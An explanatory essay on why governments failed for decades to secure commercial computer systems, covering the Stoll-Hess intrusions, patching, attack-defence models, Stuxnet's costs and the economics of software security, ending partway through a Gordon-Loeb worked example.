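# Why governments failed for decades to secure commercial computer systems, and what this means for AI

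## Commercial systems, intruders and the basic terms of computer security

Computer security is the protection of computers and their data from people who would read, change or destroy the data without permission, or disable the computers. Governments have had official warnings about it since at least the Ware Report of 1970, a study for the US Department of Defense, but spies and saboteurs still get into the systems that governments and economies depend on. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this failure more pressing, because AI models can now find flaws in software and are themselves worth stealing.

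Most of the systems discussed here are *commercial systems*, which are computer systems built from products sold on the open market, regardless of who uses them. A tax office's desktop computers are commercial systems, and so is a warship's network if it runs the same operating system.

### How governments came to buy what everyone buys

In the first decade of electronic computing, the American industry depended on the government, mainly the military. By the mid-1960s, business accounted for far more computer use, though the government still dominated the market for the fastest machines. By the mid-1970s, according to a National Academies history of the industry, the commercial market had become the main force behind the technology.

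Purchasing rules followed two decades later, when the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 and the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 pushed US agencies towards simpler, commercial-style buying. According to Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD*, agencies now had to write requirements that products already on the market could meet, wherever possible, and in a 1994 memo, Defense Secretary William Perry told contracting officers to start replacing military standards with industry ones. The case for this was strong because commercial firms brought out new products every 12 to 18 months and paid for research that the Defense Department would otherwise have had to fund.

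By 2000 even the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA were moving toward commercial off-the-shelf products, according to an expert quoted in Washington Technology's *Cyberattacks* (2000). America's allies were considering them too. NATO's *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Products in Defence Applications* (2000) discussed proposals to use them in communications, operating systems and some critical military applications. Washington Technology's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) assumed that systems would contain commercial components for the foreseeable future, but called the effect on their trustworthiness unclear.

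As a result, very different users came to share the same mistakes. In the late 1990s a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, looked at American forces in the field. It found machines "running commercial software with many known security problems". Those problems had allowed denial-of-service attacks, which put a system out of use, to blind units. The council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002) reprinted these observations. The council also described how intruders planted code in home computers and used them to launch such attacks, so a household's neglect had become a problem for strangers.

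Several groups share responsibility for securing these systems. Software and hardware companies make the products and write the corrections. The organisations that run the systems choose the products, set them up and install the corrections. In the United States, private companies own much of the *critical infrastructure*, meaning services such as power, water, telephone networks and hospitals whose failure would harm the public. Even the armed forces rely on networks they don't own. The National Academies noted in 2014 that the Department of Homeland Security has the main duty to protect federal agencies outside the military and the intelligence community. Since 2018 it has done this through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Private companies mostly defend themselves, with advice and warnings from the government. None of these groups can secure the systems alone,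 because the agency cannot rewrite a company's product and the company often cannot get its customers to install corrections.

### From flaw to patch

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software, hardware or their setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability.

GNU Emacs, a popular text editor of the 1980s, contained a good example. Its mail facility, movemail, could move a file into another user's directory. As distributed, movemail ran with the powers of the system manager, the person who controls the whole machine, and it let anyone move a file into the systems area, which held the operating system's own programs. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how an intruder turned this into an exploit. He wrote a short script that would grant him the system manager's powers. He then used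 movemail to put the script in the systems area, disguised as a utility that the computer ran automatically at regular intervals, and waited for the computer to run it.

Somebody other than the intruder has to find a hole like this before it can be closed. Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, found it by printing out the intruder's keystrokes. The finder tells the maker, who checks the report and writes a *patch*, a change to software that removes the vulnerability. For movemail, a check on where the file was going might have been enough. The maker tests that mail still arrives, then publishes the new version. Every system manager then has to hear of the patch, try it out and install it, because a patch protects only those who install it. *Remediation* is all of this work, from checking the report to installing the patch. A *zero-day* is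 a vulnerability that an intruder exploits before the maker knows of it, or before the maker has had time to fix it. The movemail hole may not have been one, since Stoll wrote that the intruder relied on techniques that others had already documented.

The process tends to stall at the last step, installing the patch. The same intruder tried known holes in a UNIX scheduling program and in another editor, vi. Both attempts failed at Berkeley because the staff had patched the holes long before, but Stoll knew of many other installations that had not. News of patches spread poorly in 1988, partly because people who knew of a hole were afraid to publicise it and partly because thousands of machines had no system manager to read the news. Automatic updates have since taken over some of the work, but the National Research Council observed that people still put off updates for fear of breaking something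 that works, and that restoring a machine from an old backup can bring a flaw back. A patch may never be installed on a *legacy system*, an old system still in use that is hard to patch, monitor or replace.

A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in. On one computer, the intruder hid his own programs among the system's software libraries. He came back almost a year later and used them to become system manager again, although the original hole had since been patched.

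To learn about such problems beforehand, a buyer needs *assurance*, which is evidence that a system's protections work as claimed. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) distinguished assurance from security features and asked for independent evaluation of both what the features do and how strong they are. UNIX's rules about who could write to which files were a security feature, but movemail bypassed them. Assurance is much harder to supply than features. An experiment can show that an attack works, but, as the National Research Council pointed out, no experiment can show that a set of defences is adequate.

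### The Berkeley break-ins

Stoll found the intruder in August 1986 because the laboratory's computer accounts did not balance. *Hunt the hacker*, Sifton's review of Stoll's later book on the case, says the gap was 75 cents and explaining it was Stoll's first assignment in a new job. Someone had created a user account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, complained that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines over MILNET, the military's unclassified network. Stoll's group deleted the account, but the intruder was already acting as system manager and trying to alter the accounting records.

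Unusually, the laboratory then let the intruder keep his access. Its staff attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, where he could not see them, and watched him for ten months.

The intruder they watched relied mostly on patience. He tried to get into about 450 computers, half of which he could not reach. On the other 220 or so, he tried obvious account names such as "root" and "guest" with default or common passwords. This failed 82 percent of the time because he lacked a valid name and password. He gained some access to about 5 percent of the machines, and got the system manager's powers outright on 2 percent. Once inside, he searched files and email for passwords, which got him into a Cray supercomputer, among other things. He also copied files of encrypted passwords to his own computer, encrypted the words in a dictionary and looked for matches. A fifth of the laboratory's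 own users had passwords that could be found this way.

He searched for words like "nuclear", "norad" (the North American air defence command), "kh-11" (a spy satellite) and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme). Nearly all of what he found was already public, though it included unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe.

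Hardly anyone else noticed him. Of the hundreds of sites he tried, five got in touch with the laboratory about an attempted break-in.

The trace led through Tymnet, a commercial data network, to a defence contractor in Virginia whose modems let any user of its local network dial out. It later led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe. The intruder's connections were too short for the telephone technicians to find the exact line, so Stoll's group wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative and left them where only a system manager could read them. The intruder spent more than an hour on them, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace. Some months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the fake files, asking for more documents.

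Getting agencies to act took longer than finding the intruder. Police forces showed little interest until someone could put a figure on the loss. Most organisations agreed that the matter was serious, but none had clear responsibility for it. According to Stoll, the common reply was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." The FBI became much more interested once new criminal laws gave it grounds to prosecute. One person told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the West German authorities had earlier had to release a different hacker because no law there forbade breaking into a computer. In March 1989 they arrested Markus Hess, the man Stoll had watched, and his associates, and accused them of espionage.

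In 1990 a court convicted Hess, Dirk Brzezinski and Peter Carl of selling military computer codes to the KGB, the Soviet security agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Guilty of Selling Codes* reports that all three got suspended sentences because, according to the judge, nobody could prove substantial damage to West Germany or its NATO partners. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German 'Hackers' Tricked KGB, Paper Says* cites a German newspaper's report that the KGB had paid large sums for "largely open information".

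### One break-in, several uses

The judge was weighing what the men had taken, not what they could have done with the same access. Security specialists have separate terms for these uses of access. *Cyber espionage* is breaking into computers to copy information. A *disruptive attack* is breaking into computers to damage or stop them, or to stop what they control. *Pre-positioning* is gaining and keeping hidden access to a system to be able to disrupt it later.

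Hess was a spy and mostly tried not to destroy anything. But before anyone detected him, he had entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thought a patient could have been seriously harmed. Hess also created an account with full privileges on an obscure gateway machine and left it unused for six months before using it to reach other computers. An intruder with a system manager's privileges can copy files, delete them, or leave and return a year later, and a login record does not show which he intends. The National Academies warned in 2014 that a first break-in may only prepare the way for hostile code that arrives later. Access alone is not always enough to cause damage, since deliberately shutting down a power station also takes some knowledge of power stations. Governments now face the same uncertainty about intent on a larger scale with the Chinese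 campaigns known as Salt Typhoon, which spied through telephone companies, and Volt Typhoon, which American officials regard as preparation for possible later attacks on critical infrastructure.

### Old weaknesses, and what "secure" can mean

Almost all the weaknesses Hess used were already known in 1986. The UNIX manual of 1984 included a case history of password security by Robert Morris and Ken Thompson. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had published a set of design principles that the National Academies were still reprinting four decades later. One is that every program should run with the fewest privileges it needs, but movemail ran with more. Another is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. A factory-set "guest" account violates this principle because it lets in anyone who knows the default password. In 1991 and again in 2002, the National Research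 Council recommended that makers ship systems with the security features switched on. Lack of technical knowledge therefore explains little of the failure. Stoll admitted that his own laboratory had assumed nobody would be interested in it and so had trusted the makers' standard settings.

Better habits would not have made Berkeley's computers impregnable. The National Research Council conceded that someone with enough time and effort can breach almost any security system. But defenders can increase the effort an attack takes. Specialists call that effort the *work factor*, a term borrowed from code-breaking, where it means the computation needed to try every key. Trying "guest" on 220 machines took Hess almost no effort. If the manufacturers had shipped those machines without default passwords, he would have needed a better idea for each one, and Stoll judged that he was no brilliant wizard.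 Even disconnecting a machine from the internet only raises the work factor. A water plant's control system, for example, may be offline but connected to a billing computer that is online.

The owner of a computer system will usually spend no more on security than they stand to lose. The National Research Council pointed out that this may be too little, because the same data or service may be worth far more to an outsider.

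Some intruders will get through anyway, so the defender also has to find them among a much larger amount of legitimate activity. Software can compare programs and traffic with known examples of hostile code, but this method misses anything new, and an attacker can evade it by altering the code slightly. Software can also look for odd behaviour, but this produces many false alarms because an intruder and an employee may do exactly the same things. Berkeley noticed Hess through a bookkeeping program that had not been written to detect intruders.

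The remaining part is recovery, which means having backups, a plan for running with fewer functions during an attack, and a way to get back to a trustworthy system. After the trace, Stoll's group concluded that to guarantee a clean system they would have to rebuild every system from source code, change all the passwords overnight and recertify each user. They judged this impractical with more than a thousand users and dozens of computers, and settled for expiring passwords, deleting old accounts, comparing some system programs with fresh copies and monitoring the incoming lines. They then hired a student for the summer to attack the systems, and he found several more holes.

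## How a single flaw can give the attacker the advantage

Even after Stoll's group had tightened its systems, a student found more holes within a summer. An *attack-defence asymmetry* is a lasting difference between the resources needed to break into systems and those needed to protect them. People have long argued over whether computers have one and which side it favours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that scholars lean towards an advantage for the attacker, though without a consensus. It lists nine arguments on each side. Two opposing arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence, are both sound because they describe different parts of a break-in. An intruder needs one flaw to get in, but then usually has to take many more steps without being noticed.

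### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, uses a simple calculation to show why one flaw can be enough for an attacker. Anderson imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to find. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, works for the British Army and has to learn of the flaws before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

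With a million flaws that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester finds about one flaw per thousand hours. Paddy therefore finds one in a year. Brian, with ten thousand times the effort, finds about 10,000. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000, and a 10 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's flaw, but the rates he states work out at 10,000 and 1 percent.)

If a product has N flaws that are equally hard to find, and the defender has fixed k of them, the chance that the attacker's flaw is among those k is k/N. Brian has fixed 10,000 of 1,000,000 flaws, so he stops Paddy only 1 percent of the time, even though he does 10,000 times as much work.

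Waiting doesn't help Brian much. After ten years he has fixed about a tenth of the flaws, but Paddy has found ten and needs only one that still works. The chance that Brian has fixed all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. To have even odds of having fixed any single flaw, Brian would have to fix half a million, which would take about 69 years of random searching. These figures also assume that every flaw Brian finds gets fixed, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would have started filtering out Brian's messages long before then. A flaw Brian has reported isn't fixed until Microsoft has patched it and the army has installed the patch.

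Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. The first is that perhaps only 1 percent of the flaws matter for security. Paddy would then need about a hundred helpers to find one in a year, but Brian's useful finds would fall in the same proportion, to 100 out of 10,000, and he would still stop Paddy only 1 percent of the time.

Removing a whole class of flaws at once does much more. Suppose half the critical flaws are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might prevent all of them, which would raise k/N from 1 percent to just over 50 percent.

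The maker could also reduce N by keeping the part of the system that enforces security so small that testers can find nearly all its flaws. Specialists had understood this since the early 1970s. Anderson did not expect anyone to sell such a system soon, because it would make work harder for the developers whose applications attract customers.

### When some flaws are easier to find than others

The k/N formula depends heavily on all flaws being equally hard to find, but real flaws vary a great deal in difficulty. Anyone could have guessed the "guest" passwords that let Hess in, while other flaws take a specialist months to find.

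Suppose that 1,000 of the million flaws are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. Brian finds practically all of these in a year. They also make up half of the flaws Paddy finds, because the easy flaws together now turn up as often as all the others combined. Making one flaw in a thousand easier to find therefore raises the chance that Brian has already fixed a flaw that Paddy finds from 1 percent to about 50 percent.

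This helps Brian less than it seems to. Paddy now finds flaws twice as fast, and every thousand hours he still finds a hard one that Brian has almost certainly missed. Brian has shut out attackers who try only easy or well-known flaws. That is worthwhile, since Hess was one of them, but it does little against an opponent who keeps searching.

How often attackers and defenders find the same flaws in practice has to be measured. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a RAND study in support of the view that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders have found, but doesn't treat the study as conclusive.

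### What widens the gap

Complexity increases the number of flaws in a product, and Windows 2000 had about 35 million lines of code. If a product grows faster than its maker's testing budget, the maker will fix a smaller share of the flaws each year, even if its testers find more of them. Complexity also makes it harder for an organisation to know what it is running and what a change will break.

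Paddy's flaw is also in every copy of Windows 2000, not only the British Army's. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that building and testing an exploit takes about the same amount of work however many people use the software. Attackers therefore concentrate on widely used products. If an exploit takes 1,000 hours to develop and works on 1,000 machines, that is one hour of work per machine. Attackers can also reuse an exploit, although each use risks revealing it to someone who will report it.

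Identical software also helps the defender up to a point, because the maker has to write a patch only once. But the exploit still works against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

A shortage of skilled labour has partly limited the attacker's advantage. Zhuo and colleagues argue that for more than a decade it forced attackers to choose between studying a few valuable targets closely and attacking thousands with generic tools. This gave some protection to organisations too small or unusual to be worth a specialist's time, but that protection may disappear if AI can do the specialist's work.

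An attacker also risks very little by failing. Hess's many wrong guesses had almost no consequences for him, and his conviction brought only a suspended sentence. Many of today's criminals risk even less because, according to Lohn, they are often based in countries that shield them from their foreign victims, and some of those countries may direct them. Anderson compared this to piracy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which was "just too easy" until the great powers agreed to deny pirates a safe haven.

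The attacker's advantage may not be equal in every operation. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the political scientist Jon Lindsay's suggestion that, as operations get larger, the difficulty of staying anonymous and of tracing an attacker may change in a way that eventually favours the defender. On that view, a small theft is easier to get away with than a large act of sabotage.

### The intruder's ten steps

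So far Paddy has only found a way in. He still has to work out where he is, gain more permissions, learn which machine holds the list, reach that machine, open the file and send a copy out. Suppose this takes ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of going unnoticed. The chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With twenty steps, it is about 12 percent. If the army improves its monitoring so that each step has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance for ten steps falls from 35 percent to about 11 percent.

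Here the defender needs to succeed only once. Brian does not have to know in advance which flaw Paddy has found, and he can watch his own network, rearrange it and put false files in it, as Stoll did.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an attacker gains nothing from having many places to strike if the defender can fully combine the warning signs from all of them. Faint traces in different places then count together. But the attacker in the model also adapts, investing in evasion when the defender is good at detection and sending a flood of alarms when the defender is good at sorting them. As a result, each further dollar of defence buys less than it first appeared to.

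The 35 percent figure assumes that the steps are independent, and often they are not. If nobody reads the logs, all ten steps go unnoticed. Hardly any of the sites Hess tried seem to have noticed him, so his chance of going unnoticed at each step was probably closer to 99 percent. At that rate, an intruder who takes ten steps stays hidden 90 percent of the time.

Detection also has to have consequences for the intruder. An intruder who gets through 35 percent of the time, and can try a similar network after being caught, has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. A state that shelters its hackers therefore removes much of the advantage that the ten steps give the defender. An alarm also helps little if the intruder has copied the file by the time anyone responds.

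### What Stuxnet cost each side

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history and politics of technology at Cornell, thinks both kinds of arithmetic leave out the organisations involved. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she accepts that a vast number of randomly scattered flaws favours the attacker in principle. But developers can check for common errors before they release a product, and users can keep scanning for flaws and updating their software. She attributes the attacker's apparent advantage mainly to "the offense's relatively simple goals and the defense's poor management".

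She wants to count what each side gains as well as what it spends. An operation favors the attacker if the attacker's benefit minus cost compares well with the defender's. This depends on who the two sides are, how skilled they are and what they want, so in her view no single balance between attacker and defender holds for all of computing.

Her test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that the United States and Israel designed to damage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The worm used four zero-days in Windows, so it would seem to be a good example of what a well-equipped Paddy can do.

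Slayton nevertheless found that the attack had probably cost more than the defence. Her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) puts the attackers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions. The attackers' main expense was intelligence. To sabotage a centrifuge quietly, they had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside it. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person rather than store it on a computer that could be hacked, so the attackers needed human spies to collect it. Yet by Slayton's account, the worm set Iran's programme back by less than three months.

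*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), an earlier master's thesis by a US Army major, reaches the opposite result, estimating that the attack cost $4.7 million and the defence $34.3 million, about seven times as much. Malone and Slayton roughly agree about what Iran spent, so they differ almost entirely on the cost of the attack. Malone counted ten staff for four years on US government salaries, their computing, one $20,000 centrifuge to test on and an extra 25 percent for secrecy, but he left out the spies. For the defence, he multiplied a guess at Iran's annual nuclear budget by the share of its budget that the American nuclear weapons agency spends on security, including physical protection. Slayton's accounting is more convincing because it includes the spying, which was the hardest part of the job. But she describes her own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and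 Lohn notes that published estimates of what attacks cost differ by a factor of a million.

Another objection is that Stuxnet proves little about other cyberattacks. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) called it a likely outlier because its target, Natanz, was hardened, isolated and rather cheap to protect. Slayton replied that she had chosen the case because it was influential, and that attacks with physical effects were becoming more common, citing the blackouts that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

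Valeriano is probably right that Natanz doesn't show what attacks cost in general, but Slayton's argument doesn't depend on that. She says that breaking into information networks is easy and fairly cheap, and that the cost rises when the attacker wants a precise physical result. Someone who only wants to copy office files or take websites offline doesn't need the knowledge of centrifuges that the Natanz attack required. When attackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with junk traffic in 2007, Malone put their costs at about $72,000, against $30.5 million for the defenders. That ratio is inflated, because it compares a few weeks of rented computers with the victims' security budgets for the whole year, but the attack was certainly cheap.

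The high cost of attacking Natanz did not protect it. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year, so a few hundred million dollars was not going to deter the United States, even if the attack delayed the programme by only weeks. She warns against complacency about power stations and other infrastructure for the same reason.

### What happens when both sides spend more

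Brian's position would change if he could search on a much larger scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked what happens to the balance when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. Let A be the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find, D the number the defender can expect to find, and N the total. As long as neither A nor D is larger than N, the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is, on average:

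A × (N − D) / N

The k/N rule applies again, with D in place of k. The attacker finds A flaws and can use only the share that the defender has missed.

In a product with ten flaws, if each side puts in enough effort to find one, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 zero-days, or flaws that the defender has missed. The figure rises to 1.6 when each side can find two flaws and 2.5 when each can find five. It then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten, when the defender has found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early on, two people searching at random mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, so more searching leaves the attacker with fewer. A wall along a border works in a similar way. The second half adds far more protection than the first, because invaders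 can walk around the wall until it is finished.

Paddy and Brian are still at the start of this curve. If both had fifty times as much time, the number of flaws Paddy could use would rise from one to 25, but it would fall to zero if both had a hundred times as much.

That last figure is too optimistic, because the model assumes that the defender keeps finding flaws at the same rate until none are left. A random search slows down as fewer flaws remain. With this slowdown included, Paddy still has about 37 usable flaws when both budgets are a hundred times larger, and the number drops to about three only when they are five hundred times larger. The number of usable flaws does eventually start to fall as budgets grow, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found when they relaxed the assumption themselves, but only at much larger budgets.

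They also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. This is one reason they thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous.

Their other assumption, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, is harder to accept for a commercial product. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models attacks on AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any set of flaws and shows how much depends on this assumption. If the set is finite, every remaining flaw keeps some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing, and repairs work and last, then the defender will eventually fix everything. With his 1 percent chance per flaw per year, Brian would need a little over 1,800 years to be 99 percent sure he had fixed them all. If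 new flaws keep being added, each may eventually be fixed, yet there can still be an unfixed flaw at every moment. A maker that releases a new version every couple of years has this problem unless its testers remove flaws faster than its programmers add them.

The curve also turns only if defenders spend more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about the many organisations that invest little in security. In the formula, if A doubles while D stays the same, the number of zero-days doubles.

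### Technical limits and human choices

Legislation can't remove some of the attacker's advantages. Different testers find different flaws, so an attacker may find one the defender missed. Copies of a program are identical, so an attack that works on one works on the others. If a product has a very large number of flaws, the defender has to find nearly all of them to stop a patient attacker, who needs only one. These facts are enough to explain why a capable intelligence service can usually get into a large commercial system, even a well-run one.

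But the quantities in the formulas are mostly the result of decisions. Makers decide how much code to ship and which tools to write it with, so they largely set N. How much of k is useful depends on whether makers write patches promptly, whether customers install them, and whether governments that learn of a flaw keep it for their own use. The chance that an intruder's next step goes unnoticed depends on whether anyone is paid to look, and what happens to the intruder afterwards depends on police forces and foreign ministries.

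Many successful break-ins do not need the attacker's mathematical advantage. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Bellovin describes an intrusion into a US Navy network, reportedly by Iran. The intruders got in through older systems, apparently using SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form on a website. Ordinary criminals used the same technique every day, and the network apparently had little internal security to stop anyone who got past the website. Bellovin concluded that defence can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

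Slayton's explanation, poor management, fits the Navy's case well but Brian's much less well, since he was diligent and had a huge budget. A safer compiler and a smaller trusted core would have helped him most, but those decisions belonged to the company that sold the product.

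## Why the software market put features before security

Safer compilers and smaller trusted cores cost a software company money and delay its products. Customers have seldom paid extra for the added security, and courts have seldom made a company pay when a flaw in its product let an intruder in. Most companies therefore have had sound business reasons to assign their programmers to new features instead.

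### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when sellers know more than buyers do. Anderson applied this to security and illustrated it with used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000, the average. No owner of a good car will accept that, so only lemons stay on sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

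Software buyers have even less information than car buyers, who can ask a mechanic to inspect the car. No test can prove a program secure. Anderson and Tyler Moore add in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that often even the maker does not know how secure its software is. If a company spends an extra $10 million removing flaws, most customers will see no difference between its product and a rival's cheaper one, so it can't recover the money by charging more.

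The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the 1991 study *Computers at Risk*, gives the example of Secure Server, a database program from the software company Sybase. Sybase released it in February 1990 after spending five years developing it to meet a US government security rating. The Air Force adopted it for the system that monitored military airlift worldwide. But officials were still reviewing the criteria for rating databases, so the Air Force would use the program for a year before it saw any official evaluation. Secure Server may have been excellent, but a company with a much worse product could have made the same promises, and the Air Force would have had trouble telling the difference.

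Economists have proposed ways to measure security so that buyers can compare programs. One is to look at what researchers charge for a newly found flaw. If they will sell a flaw in one program for $1,000 but want $100,000 for a flaw in another, the second program is probably harder to break into. By 2006 two firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, were openly buying flaws and reporting them to their subscribers and the software's makers, but they did not publish their prices, so software buyers could not use them to compare programs. Anderson and Moore also argued that such a firm has an incentive to leak flaws to people who would attack non-subscribers, because this could make its subscriptions more valuable.

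### What vendors heard from customers

Several hardware and software companies interviewed for *Computers at Risk* said that security was hard to sell. Managers were reluctant to pay for it. Customers described security features they would like but never said they would refuse to buy a product without them. One vendor advertised essentially the same operating system for its functions to people with a single computer and for its security to people with a network. Some shops reportedly avoided security products altogether because the subject "dampens enthusiasm". In one survey, only 17 percent of sites at the 1,000 largest American companies used network security systems, as did 10 percent of other sites.

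The pattern of sales supports the vendors, although they had an interest in blaming their customers and the committee admitted that its market data were limited and of questionable quality. Add-on software that controlled access to IBM mainframes sold mostly to organisations that federal or state rules required to have such controls. Banks had also improved their protection because of laws and regulations.

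Some of the weak demand for security was reasonable. The committee listed the incidents that took up most of a corporate security officer's time. In one, two managers took valuable data from their company's computer and tried to sell it to a competitor. In another, an employee lowered the bills of customers who paid him to do it. These people had permission to use the data they misused, so stronger barriers against outsiders would not have stopped them. Their employers wanted detailed logs and better tools for searching them, and had little interest in the protections the committee thought were needed.

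Few buyers had experienced an attack from outside, and those who had seldom talked about it. Published estimates of total losses ranged from millions to billions of dollars. A manager who wanted an expensive safeguard had to persuade superiors with figures that nobody trusted, while everyone could see that the safeguard would slow the computers down and annoy the staff.

### "Ship it on Tuesday"

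A program becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can exchange files and other companies write software that works with it. Economists call this a network effect. Developers who expected the PC to outsell the Mac therefore wrote for the PC first, which gave customers another reason to choose the PC. Software also costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave. According to Anderson, these conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, so releasing a product early matters more than making it sound. He called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

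A company competing to make its platform the standard also has to please the developers who write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT, Microsoft's business operating system in the 1990s, had controls over who could do what. But most applications ran with an administrator's powers or needed risky system services, so the controls often made no difference.

UNIX followed a similar course. It started out more secure than most commercial systems of its day, but academic programmers, who worried little about intruders, added ways to log in to a machine and run commands on it remotely. When UNIX spread to businesses, customers demanded these features even though they made systems harder to secure. Multics, the first commercial operating system with security as a design goal, earned a high government security rating in 1985, but by 1990 its owner was preparing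 to discontinue it.

The National Academies estimated that a vendor with better security than its competitors could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same protection in every product.

A company can change its priorities once it has won its market, as Microsoft did in 2002, but by then its customers have years of files and programs that depend on the old design. The race for users best explains weak security in operating systems and other mass-market platforms. It explains much less about specialised products, such as the control software in a water plant, because a few suppliers sell them to buyers who rarely switch. For these products, the buyers' inability to judge security probably matters more.

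### Licences that disclaim liability

American commercial law gives the buyer of ordinary goods an implied warranty that they are fit for their usual purpose. The seller may owe damages even for a defect it could not have discovered. Makers of PC software almost always disclaimed this warranty in their licences. By 1991 a customer typically accepted the licence by opening the shrink-wrapped package. Under its terms, the program came "as is", and the maker usually had only to replace a faulty disk, repair substantial errors or refund the fee. If an intruder used a flaw in a $100 program to destroy $50,000 worth of work, the maker would owe at most about $100.

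Vendors had reasons for these terms. They earned only tens or hundreds of dollars from each copy, and the disclaimers helped keep prices low. Nobody can guarantee that a complex program contains no errors, and heavy liability might have scared investors away from new companies. The committee accepted much of this and opposed making vendors pay for every error regardless of fault. But it thought the industry was mature enough that "total insulation" from the consequences of failure was no longer justified, and it asked Congress to consider moving some of the risk from users to vendors. It also welcomed signs that courts were becoming more willing to hold vendors liable. Fifteen years later, Anderson and Moore found that vendors were still passing most of the risk to others. Governments were also slow to write product-safety laws for software.

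Banks offer some evidence that liability can improve security. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or give the money back. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that British bank staff became careless because they knew complaints would not be taken seriously. The comparison is not conclusive, because the countries' banking systems differed in other ways, but it suggests that the European banks were spending their money badly.

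### Harm to other people

In economics, an *externality* is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide whether to prevent it, as with air pollution. The economist Hal Varian gave the example of the denial-of-service attacks of early 2000, which intruders launched against well-known websites from other people's computers. In Anderson's retelling, people might happily pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves but would hardly pay $1 to stop their computers from being used to attack Amazon. Varian wanted to charge the operators of the networks that the attack traffic came from, since they could put pressure on their users.

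Externalities also delay the spread of better technology. More secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems existed in 2006, but early adopters would gain little until many others followed, so most organisations waited. SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers securely, spread much faster because a company could benefit from using it on its own machines even if no other company did.

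### The Gordon-Loeb model

How much does a sensible firm spend when it considers only its own losses? Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the best-known answer. In their model, a firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. L is the money it would lose in a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The chance that an attempt succeeds is v if the firm spends nothing extra, and it falls to S(z) if the firm spends z. The firm's expected gain from the spending is

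[v − S(z)] × L − z

A firm should spend on security until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar, because any further spending would cost more than it saves.

Suppose someone is certain to attack a firm, and the chance of a breach is 0.4/(1+z), where z is the firm's security spending in millions of dollars. The firm would lose $10 million in a breach, and its customers and other outsiders would lose another $30 million. The total cost in each case is the spending plus the expected loss.

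| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Total cost to the firm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $4.0 million | $16.0 million |
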